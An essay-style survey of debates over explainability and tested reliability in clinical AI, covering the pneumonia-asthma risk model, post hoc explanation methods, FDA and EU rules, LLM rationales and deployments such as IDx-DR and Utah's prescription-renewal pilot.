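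The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk, since they had trained on the same kind of data. They knew ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern, but a person could see the weight on asthma and change it.

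Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a kind of model that replaces the fixed weights of a risk score with curves:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one fact, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a chart for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw any that seems dangerous. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02. The readable model therefore gave up little or no accuracy, so London's choice between accuracy and explanation hardly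 arose for this task.

The curves again showed the asthma pattern, and also lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the readable rules did not include them.

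Critics conclude that people must be able to read a model before they use it on patients. Their case is strengthened because ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem. In held-out records from the same hospitals, the patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care and survived, so the dangerous prediction would have counted as correct. Validation at other hospitals would have given the same result wherever doctors treated asthma patients the same way.

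London replies that the model was accurate but the proposed use was wrong. It estimated patients' risk of death under usual care, but a decision about admission depends on their risk before any care. Every patient's outcome in the records reflected some treatment, so the mismatch affected more than the patients with asthma. The same model could have been useful for other purposes, such as identifying groups of patients who often die despite standard treatment and might need more. London proposes establishing what question the data can answer, testing the system on that question and forbidding other uses. He also thinks readable models carry a danger, because a doctor who sees a plausible association may mistake it for a cause.

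Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees with the other side that the original model is correct for actuarial purposes and that correctness depends on how people will use it. The two sides disagree about how a hospital would find out in time that a model is wrong for its intended use. Someone could have rejected the model for admissions without seeing the asthma rule, by noticing that the records described treated patients. But in the 1990s, the readable rule alerted an experienced team that was preparing a clinical trial of such models.

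A prospective trial, which London recommends, could have revealed the danger, but possibly only after patients with asthma had gone home and died. Running the software silently alongside normal care would have been safe, but it would not have revealed the danger, because the patients with asthma would still have gone to intensive care. The researchers therefore needed to make some judgement about safety before any prospective trial.

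### How far a model resembles a drug

Drug developers face a similar difficulty, since they must decide which substances are safe enough to try on people. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) ask what developers of medical AI can learn from the way researchers turn a promising molecule into a treatment. They build on Jonathan Kimmelman and London's idea that a drug becomes a treatment only when combined with information about the dose, the timing, the patients who should get it and the outcome to expect. Through trials, researchers gradually find the combinations that work and the limits beyond which the drug stops helping.

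Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar package of information for software, called a learning ensemble. It states the system's purpose and the conditions under which it works, including its users, equipment and input data. It also reports how well the system performs, with separate results for important patient groups. The package should give people reason to think that the system is reliable where its developers built it, and help them judge whether it will be reliable elsewhere. In the pneumonia case, they side with London. A record of the model's purpose and of how doctors had treated the patients in its data could have shown that the model was unfit for deciding admissions.

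They call the comparison between software and drugs a generative analogy, meaning that it suggests a research strategy. They do not claim it proves that software can be tested like a drug, and the strategy may fail where software and drugs differ.

In a passage that Pierce and colleagues quote, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, points out that aspirin's mechanism is constant over time, while many opaque algorithms change as they receive new information. A trial of last year's version may therefore provide little evidence about this year's. Developers can avoid this by freezing the software, but patients and diseases still change. Ratti and Zuchowski mention a model that learns to recognise COVID-19 by symptoms such as loss of smell. If the virus mutates and that symptom becomes rarer, the model becomes less accurate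 even if its software stays the same.

A model also differs from a drug in that its performance depends partly on the hospital using it. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, even if patients respond to it differently, but a model's inputs depend on local equipment and record-keeping. In the pneumonia data, 91 percent of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, because staff had not measured it or had assumed that it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered everyone's actual heart rate would therefore give the model values that were absent from its training data, most of them normal.

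The output can depend just as much on local definitions. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. Even models that followed the same guideline could define "weight" differently, as the patient's measured, estimated or ideal weight. Two models could both be 90 percent accurate while predicting different things. A doctor who doesn't know which definition a model uses can't tell what to do about a positive result.

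Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between hospitals. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Durán reports that in Denmark and South Korea only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians. Those clinicians could have been wrong, but the disagreement still means that success in one country was poor evidence of success in another. A well-known sepsis model also failed external validation.

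A model's results can mean something different in a new place, even if the model works equally well there. For example, suppose a hypothetical test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity is used on 1,000 people in a specialist clinic, where 10 percent have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 people who are ill and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are not, so half of its positive results are correct.

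Now use the same test on 1,000 people in a general screening programme where 1 percent have the disease. It flags 9 of the 10 people who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not. Only 9 of the 108 positive results are true, or about 8 percent. The general formula, where p is the share of people who have the disease, is:

share of positives that are true = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

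A doctor who learned in the specialist clinic that a positive result means a 50 percent chance of disease would be badly wrong in the screening programme. Negative results are more reassuring there, because the share of people with negative results who are ill falls from about 1.2 percent to 0.1 percent. The same arithmetic applies to blood tests, and it requires no understanding of the disease. But the example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they may change too, for instance if people in the screening programme have milder disease that is harder to detect.

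### Who chooses the limits

Reliabilists can accept all these differences and ask hospitals to do more testing. Before using a model, a hospital would validate it on its own patients. It would then monitor the results, repeat the validation after each update, and restrict the model to the uses and patients that the evidence covers. London, Ratti and Zuchowski, and Cabitza and Jurman all recommend parts of this programme.

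Local validation requires many patients when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a hospital would need to establish the true diagnosis of about 10,000 people to find 100 with the disease. If the software detected 90 of those 100 cases, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be six percentage points above or below 90 percent. Small hospitals will often have to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and someone will then have to judge whether their patients are similar enough to the patients studied.

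A hospital cannot validate a model separately for every possible group of patients, so someone must decide which differences are likely to matter. That judgement sometimes needs only statistics, as when the new hospital has a different scanner or a lower prevalence, but in other cases it takes knowledge of the disease. Staff also have to choose what to monitor, and monitoring detects mistakes only after they have happened. If a hospital had used the pneumonia model for admissions, a rise in deaths among patients with asthma would have revealed the mistake only if someone had thought to count those deaths separately.

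Ratti and Zuchowski give an example in which biological knowledge exposed an error that a performance score had hidden. In 2020 a research group reported that machine learning could use traces of microbial DNA in tumour samples to distinguish 32 types of cancer with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. Another group showed in 2023 that the result was invalid. Much of the supposed microbial DNA was probably human, because tumour DNA is heavily mutated and databases of microbes contain mislabelled human sequences. One warning sign, which a reader needed some microbiology to recognise, was that some of the microbes were known only from extreme environments and had never been reported in people.

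So reliabilism depends on biomedical understanding for at least some of the limits it recommends. The people who design the tests can supply this understanding, and neither the software nor the doctor using it needs to have it. London can accept this, since he objects to making explanation a general requirement for software and never proposes testing software without experts. But this dependence weakens the comparison with aspirin. Doctors could use aspirin safely for decades without knowing its mechanism partly because they could see how patients responded, whereas the asthma pattern looked accurate in the same records that researchers would have used to check it.

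It is harder to say whether experts can choose the right limits without seeing inside the model. Ratti and Zuchowski call transparency redundant for evaluating these systems, yet they include explanation tools in their package because these can show that a model relies on irrelevant parts of an image. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* also allows for explanation tools in safety reviews. Caruana's evidence that experts need to look inside is suggestive but incomplete, because he used a different model to infer what the old neural network had learned about chest pain and heart disease. If he is right, the researchers of the 1990s missed those patterns even though they already knew from the asthma case what to look for.

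## The view that the clinician must be the one who understands

The experts who test a model can limit what hospitals use it for, but they are not there when it gives advice about a particular patient. Some doctors, philosophers and lawmakers hold that the clinician who receives the advice must understand enough to judge it, reject it when it is wrong and justify the decision to the patient. On this view, the software itself need not understand anything, and MYCIN's advice about cholera was tolerable as long as the doctor could see what it left out.

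Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, take three reasons for this requirement from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. A clinician who cannot follow how a system reached its output may not be justified in accepting it. She also cannot tell whether the output reflects a bias or an accidental pattern in the data. And if she disagrees with the software, she has no rational way to work out whether her judgment or its output is correct.

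### What the clinician would have to understand

"Understanding the software" could mean knowing how the model works as a whole, knowing why it gave one particular output, or knowing its limits and its record in testing. A radiologist may know a program's error rates, for example, without knowing how it works or why it flagged a particular scan.

Almost nobody knows how a deep neural network works as a whole. It has millions of internal numbers or more, and small changes to the training data, including the order of the examples, can produce a different model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) points out that very few clinicians could explain how ultrasound or computed tomography works either, and medicine seems to manage without that knowledge. He therefore treats opacity as a problem only where it interferes with a purpose. The two purposes he names in medicine are checking that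 a model will work on new patients and helping clinicians and software make good decisions together.

Checking a model on new patients is mostly a job for developers and auditors. Grote cites a 2021 study of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the models relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. The researchers discovered this by investigating what the models responded to, and a doctor who saw only a positive result could not have discovered it.

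Knowing the reasons for one output helps a clinician contest it. In Grote's toy example, software predicts that a patient in intensive care will suffer kidney failure, and an explanation attributes 25 percent of the prediction to age, 20 percent to high blood pressure and 15 percent to creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. If the doctor knows that the laboratory mixed up the creatinine sample, she can see from the explanation that the mistake probably affected the prediction. She couldn't see this from the risk figure alone.

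A tool's limits and its track record help the clinician decide how far to trust it in general. If the developers tested it only on adults, she has a reason to ignore it when the patient is a child. But she cannot tell from a good track record whether today's output is one of the errors.

How much a clinician can do with any of this depends on how her knowledge compares with the software's performance. Grote contrasts software that is about as accurate as a specialist, such as a second reader of mammograms, with software that is far more accurate, such as some programs that predict kidney failure from health records. A radiologist who disagrees with the second reader can look at the mammogram again. A doctor who disagrees with the kidney prediction can check a few of the facts behind it, but she can't redo an estimate that draws on more facts than a person can weigh, so she has to rely largely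 on the program's track record. This is awkward for the view that the clinician must be the one who understands, because she needs advice most from software that is far more accurate than she is, and that advice is the hardest for her to judge.

### The case for interpretable models

Building models that clinicians can understand is one way to give them more to judge. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend this approach against London, who had called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". They accept that London's comparison with aspirin is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, but they think a less accurate system that clinicians understand may sometimes benefit patients more than a more accurate, opaque one.

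Proponents of this view argue mainly that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's output even when following it would give better results. This happens most often when the users are experts, when they have seen the algorithm make even a minor mistake, and when they find it opaque.

A made-up example shows how aversion could outweigh accuracy. Suppose doctors alone make the correct diagnosis in 80 cases out of 100, an opaque program in 95 and a readable program in 90. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque program half the time and the readable one nine times out of ten, and that whether they follow a program has nothing to do with whether it is right. The expected numbers of correct diagnoses are:

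opaque program: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 80 = 87.5

readable program: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89

The readable program does better only because doctors are assumed to follow it more often. If they followed both programs equally often, the opaque one would do better.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if clinicians' preference for them is a prejudice, since clinicians may otherwise refuse to use the software. This is sensible advice for designers but a weak argument for requiring clinicians to understand the software. The same reasoning would support giving doctors a false explanation that made them comfortable, and it would no longer apply if they got used to opaque tools. Patients may not share the preference. The paper mentions a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health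 care than in other settings.

The paper also argues that accuracy matters less for some jobs. In interviews by Carrie Cai and colleagues, some users wanted a pathology program to be as accurate as possible. Others thought it should point out suspicious regions for the pathologist to interpret, and one said it "doesn't have to be very accurate". Such a user may care more about why the program picked a region. That seems reasonable for the regions it marks, but a pathologist who trusts the program to direct her attention may look less carefully at the regions it leaves unmarked.

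The loss of accuracy may also be smaller than London assumes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models often match opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or a laboratory result. Caruana's pneumonia model is an example. Matching opaque models is harder with images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning.

Grote examines this claim by separating strong from moderate interpretability. Strong interpretability means using a simple model, such as logistic regression or a decision tree, which sorts patients through a series of questions. Grote doubts that such models can replace the best image classifiers, since the first studies to report expert accuracy in reading medical images all used deep learning. Simple models can also become hard to follow, as a decision tree does when it has enough branches. Moderate interpretability means building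 readable parts into a deep network.

His example of the moderate kind is a program for mammograms that Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues published in 2021. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, pixel by pixel. The network learned typical examples of these edges, called prototypes, and the training procedure penalised it for using irrelevant parts of an image. When the program assesses a new mammogram, it highlights the relevant regions, compares them with the prototypes and estimates the probability of cancer from the comparison. A radiologist can look at the same regions and prototypes and judge whether they are alike.

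The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the program's was about 0.07 lower. Grote considers this close, though a patient might not. He also notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have performed, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the program interpretable. Nor, he adds, had anyone yet shown that the design reduces diagnostic errors. It may also work poorly for diseases that medicine understands less well than breast lumps, since somebody has to know what the prototypes should show.

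Grote still thinks interpretable design is the most promising approach. He admits that the choice between two kinds of system may depend on values. One kind performs superbly in some conditions but can fail badly, while the other behaves steadily in different places and people understand it reasonably well. He prefers the second kind for medicine. But a model can be interpretable without being steady or safe. The readable rules in the pneumonia project also contained the asthma pattern, and being able to read them helped only because somebody noticed it.

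### How a post hoc explanation is made

Developers who want to keep an opaque model can explain its outputs afterwards. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. The opaque model still makes the predictions, but developers train a second, simpler model to reproduce them, and the clinician sees the simpler model, or a summary of it, as the explanation.

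A common technique is called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For the patient with the kidney prediction, it would work like this:

1. The software makes many copies of her record and changes a few facts in each.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy.
3. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the real record.
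4. It displays the facts with the largest weights.

In symbols, the software looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy of the record, f(z) is the opaque model's output for it and g(z) is the simple model's output. The factor π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the patient, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. No term in the formula depends on whether the patient's kidneys fail, so if the opaque model is wrong about her, a good explanation will reproduce the mistake. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard similarly distinguish explaining a judgement (saying how someone reached it) from justifying it (showing that it is a good one).

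The explanation also holds only for patients similar to the one being explained. If an opaque model's risk estimate rose steeply between the ages of 70 and 75 and was flat at all other ages, LIME would give age a large weight for a patient of 72 and almost none for a patient of 85. Both weights would be correct, but a doctor who generalised from either would misunderstand the model.

The usual explanation for an image model's output is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects that output. Grote objects that these maps show clinicians where to look but not what they should see there. If the map highlights a shadow on the lung, the radiologist still doesn't know whether the model responded to the shadow's edge, its density or something else in the same place.

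### Whether an approximation helps or misleads

Babic and colleagues think regulators should not require such explanations. The simpler model only approximates the original, since a perfect copy could simply replace it. Its explanations may also have no causal connection to the original model's prediction. A clinician who reads them gets a false impression of knowing how the original model works, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

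They also point out that changing a few pixels can produce a very different, even conflicting, explanation. After a mistake, investigators who rely on the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place. And if regulators approved only models that are easy to approximate, developers would have to give up some accurate ones, especially for images and genetic data.

One experiment gives good support to their worry about false impressions. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks whose internal numbers were random. The maps often hardly differed. A random network has learned nothing about the images, so a map that looks the same for both cannot show what the trained network learned. Grote reports that other researchers later found the same problem in models for medical diagnosis.

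Babic and colleagues instead recommend more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, which puts them closer to London's view than to the view that clinicians must understand. They note that many doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing the design or results of the trials behind them. They make an exception for decisions about fairness. If software helps decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because patients should be able to know the rules in advance.

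Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring answer these objections in the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal. Hatherley was also the first author of the 2022 paper, which listed the limits of post hoc explanations and denied that they settle the debate. That is compatible with the later paper's claim that such explanations are useful but not a complete solution.

Part of the defence is that doctors already rely on explanations from human experts, which often don't match the process by which those experts reached their judgement. The paper also points out that scientific models can aid understanding even though they are literally false. On this account, a clinician needs functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how the output would change if the inputs changed. The paper cites one experiment in which post hoc explanations improved this ability and another in which they made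 radiologists more accurate, although other experiments have found no benefit or even harm.

This convincingly answers the objection that an approximation must be useless. If LIME correctly shows that a lower creatinine reading would greatly reduce the predicted risk, the doctor knows something useful about the software, whatever is happening inside it. But the answer applies only to explanations that track the model's behaviour. The maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested often didn't, and a clinician looking at a single map can't tell whether it does.

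The comparison with human experts also needs a qualification, because an expert can give a reason that someone else can check against the patient. When a colleague says that a lump looks malignant because its edge is ragged, the doctor can look at the edge. The remark is useful even if the colleague really reached the diagnosis by an unconscious impression. A heat map gives the doctor no such reason to check. The defence partly accounts for this by including a recommendation to combine post hoc explanations with information about how the developers designed the system, what data they used and where it fails. Much of the justification then comes from the tool's record, which a clinician could have without an explanation of the individual output.

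### Independent review in US law

American law uses the clinician's understanding to decide which software the FDA must regulate. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support software does not count as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on the current guidance, lists four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

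Under the rule about images, the FDA regulates IDx-DR and programs that read scans, no matter how well their makers explain the software. Software that makes recommendations to patients also remains a device.

The FDA published the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, replacing a version from 2022. The guidance is not binding, but in it the FDA describes what would satisfy the requirement of independent review. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should also list the inputs it needs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The output should alert the clinician to anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. These recommendations apply even to complex or proprietary software.

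Most of this information concerns the tool's limits and record. In the guidance, the FDA also says that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. The FDA does not ask for a model that clinicians can read, and it lists AI techniques among the methods a developer might summarise. One of its examples is a program that lists treatment options for kidney failure from practice guidelines. The clinician can read those guidelines, and the FDA expects clinicians to have the time and training to do so.

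The FDA is stricter about software for time-critical decisions because it thinks people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still oversee the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, as it would a sepsis alarm. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

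Software that fails the test of independent review is regulated as a device, and its maker has to satisfy the FDA. The law therefore requires either that a clinician can check the advice or that a regulator has checked the product. This is a compromise between this section's view and the view that tested reliability is enough. But the regulator's check can be weaker than the one London wants. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the market by a route that requires substantial equivalence to an existing device but usually not a clinical trial.

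### Understanding as a duty in Europe and a policy of the AMA

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that users be able to understand regulated software, whereas American law treats the user's understanding as a reason not to regulate. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its performance for particular groups of people.

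Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and to stop the system. The degree of oversight depends on the risk and the system's autonomy, so the article does not seem to require a doctor to review every case.

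Neither article applies to clinical AI yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

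The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, goes further than either law. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies saying that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA calls physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. TechTarget reports that the association will help write standards for how decision-support tools cite evidence, how developers validate them and how well they explain their advice. It will also press for audits of AI tools for clinical review, every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

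AMA chief executive John Whyte said in the association's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that patients deserve decisions guided by "a physician who understands their individual needs". He is asking for clinical understanding, which reading a model's weights would not provide. In an earlier policy, the AMA had asked for explanations that physicians can interpret and act on. The AMA represents doctors, who have an interest in keeping control of these decisions, so its policies are better evidence of what the profession wants than of what keeps patients safe. Taken literally, the June policy also conflicts with the use of autonomous systems such as IDx-DR.

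### When an LLM writes its own rationale

The FDA's kidney example involves a guideline that exists apart from the software. An LLM can generate both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Suppose an LLM recommends an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and adds that she has no allergies, that her kidneys are normal and that the national guideline prefers this drug. Covington lists AI among the subjects that the 2026 guidance does not address, so it is unclear how far such an explanation counts as the basis for the recommendation.

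A clinician could treat an LLM's rationale for recommending a drug as a report of how the model arrived at it. She would then be relying on the software to describe itself, and whether LLMs do this faithfully is disputed. XPLAIN could draw on a record of its steps, but an LLM produces its rationale the same way it produces any other text.

Or she could treat the paragraph as an argument and check it. She can look up the patient's allergies and kidney tests in the record, open the guideline, and see whether the choice of drug follows from them. The check is independent because neither the record nor the guideline comes from the model, and it works even if the rationale has nothing to do with how the model chose the drug. A doctor can make the same check when a colleague mentions a ragged edge.

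The clinician cannot detect what the paragraph leaves out this way. If the patient also takes a medicine that interacts dangerously with the antibiotic, every sentence of the rationale can be true and the recommendation still wrong. To find the omission, she has to read the record herself or already know what to look for. Engineers can help by having the surrounding software list the documents and test results it gave the model. This list is more trustworthy than the model's own account because ordinary code produces it, but it shows only what the model received, not what influenced the answer.

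A full review may therefore take about as long as making the decision without the software. A hospital that bought the LLM to save time will be tempted to accept a less thorough review, such as a quick check that the rationale sounds right. A clinician who does only that is relying on the model for both the advice and the reasons to accept it, which is hard to reconcile with the legal requirement that she not rely primarily on the software.

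## The view that people, institutions and software decide together

How well a clinician can check an LLM's advice depends on how much time the hospital gives her and which records the software shows her, and she often controls neither. People who hold the fourth view conclude that testing only the software, or only the clinician's understanding, leaves out much of what determines a patient's care. They want to judge the whole arrangement, including who does each part of the work, what information each person has and how patients fare.

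### Distributed cognition

This view draws on distributed cognition, the theory that groups of people and tools do some cognitive work together and that researchers can best study that work by looking at the whole group. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the theory partly by watching navigators on a US Navy ship, as he describes in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship used sighting instruments to measure the directions of landmarks and reported them by telephone to a colleague, who logged them. Another sailor drew a line on the chart for each direction and found the ship's position where the lines met.

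No sailor did the whole calculation, and the sailors taking readings could not see the chart while the one plotting them could not see the landmarks. The equipment did part of the work too, since ruling a line on a printed chart saves a lot of trigonometry. Hutchins followed the information from the sight of a landmark to a number, an entry in the log and then a pencil line. If he had tested only each sailor's knowledge of navigation, he would have missed how the team caught mistakes. The three lines drawn on the chart seldom met exactly, so they enclosed a small triangle, and the team took an unusually large triangle as a sign that a reading was probably wrong.

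Hazlehurst, McMullen and Gorman (2007), in *Distributed cognition in the heart room*, applied the theory to open-heart surgery by studying how the surgeon worked with the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. The team stops the heart with a fluid called cardioplegia and usually repeats the dose at intervals to protect the muscle. The surgeon can see the heart and knows how much of the repair is left. The perfusionist can read the pressure and flow of the fluid and the time since the last dose. Neither has all the information needed to decide when to give the next dose.

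The surgeon and perfusionist build a shared understanding of the operation by talking. Hazlehurst and colleagues identified six types of spoken exchange between them. Some made the current situation clear to both, and others let each anticipate what the other was about to do. For example, if the surgeon mentions that he needs ten more minutes, the perfusionist can prepare another dose before he asks for it. The two also added to the team's knowledge by sharing what they discovered during the operation.

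Surgical staff do much of their planning before the operation starts. *Getting the right tools for the job*, another study of heart surgery, describes how staff lay out instruments and equipment to make the expected steps easy, and how they replan when something unexpected happens. The people who set up clinical software also make some actions easier than others, but they are seldom present to replan during care.

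Distributed cognition is a theory about how work gets done. It does not imply that a heart-lung machine understands surgery, and it does not determine who deserves blame when an operation goes wrong.

### The steps of a clinical decision

A clinical decision that involves software has at least seven steps:

1. Someone chooses which patients the tool sees.
2. A person or a program gathers data about the patient.
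3. A person or a program proposes options.
4. Someone sets the threshold for action, the point at which a finding is serious or probable enough to act on.
5. A person or a program chooses an option for this patient.
6. Someone carries it out.
7. Someone follows up to find out whether it worked.

Doctors shared the steps of a patient's care with others long before AI. A laboratory runs the blood test, a guideline committee recommends the level at which to treat, and a pharmacist dispenses the drug. Clinical AI changes who does which step, and the changes differ from place to place.

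### An LLM as a second opinion

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Eight used AI every day. Fourteen used LLMs as a source of ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered, and nine used them to check a judgement they had already made. Fourteen said that the decision stays with the doctor. One of them said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

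In this arrangement, the software proposes some of the options and the doctor does almost everything else. She decides which patients to ask about, types in the facts, makes the choice and sees the patient again. The institution does very little. Most of the trainees used free applications on their own devices, and seven worked in practices with no AI built into their systems. Probably no one at those practices had tested the tools or was monitoring the results.

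The trainees' reports may understate the model's influence, since people do not always notice what has swayed them. Three admitted to cases where the model's answer had strongly influenced them or nearly had. Some thought the temptation to rely on the model was greater in general practice because they worked alone, while in a hospital they could have called a senior doctor. If they are right, a practice could make its doctors less dependent on the model by giving them a colleague to call, without changing the software.

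A model that gives a second opinion from the notes alone, or only from what the doctor types, also depends on which facts she selected. If she leaves out a symptom because she thinks it is irrelevant, the model cannot point out that it may matter. Štajduhar (2026), in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, points out that a patient may have stopped taking a medicine without anyone recording it, and that an experienced doctor may notice and ask. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and found that much of their reasoning never enters the patient's notes.

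Whoever designs how clinicians and software work together also has some influence on the decision. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with LLMs and described 17 recurring patterns in how people divide the work with them. They tried these patterns on real diagnostic cases and found that the role they gave the model could change its outputs and the resulting decision. A hospital that sets up an LLM to comment on the doctor's diagnosis may therefore get different advice from one that sets it up to list alternatives, even with the same model and patient.

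### Retinal screening without a clinician

The makers and regulator of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease, made most of the choices in advance. The FDA authorised it in 2018 for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy (diabetic damage to the retina). Clinic staff decide whom to invite within those limits, and they take the photographs. The program can then recommend only referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it recommends neither.

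The threshold is either "more than mild" retinopathy, which the makers defined using a standard research scale, or signs of swelling in the central part of the retina. Nobody at the clinic can change it for a particular patient. The trial by Abràmoff and colleagues also had fixed targets of more than 85 percent sensitivity and more than 82.5 percent specificity. The program exceeded both, and it could analyse the photographs of about 96 percent of patients.

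A program can meet a target of 85 percent sensitivity and still miss up to 15 of every 100 people with the disease. The makers and the FDA judged this acceptable before any patients were photographed. In the trial, the program missed the disease in 25 people. In ordinary use, a clinic would have told them to come back in a year.

After a positive result, the clinic has to make the referral, a specialist has to have a free appointment, and the patient has to attend and accept treatment. If the nearest specialist has a year-long waiting list, even an accurate program may do little for patients' sight. A trial that ends with the program's output does not measure what happens afterwards, which is a good reason to evaluate the whole process of care as well as the software.

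### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making". The rules are in a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. It lasts twelve months and allows one extension of up to twelve more.

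Under the contract, the state does not enforce certain laws against Doctronic, including the one against practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the terms. Patients can still seek legal remedies. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine.
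2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that supplies records of dispensed medicines.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and any recent changes in her health.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
5. In the first phase, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
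6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor with any concerns.

The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point.

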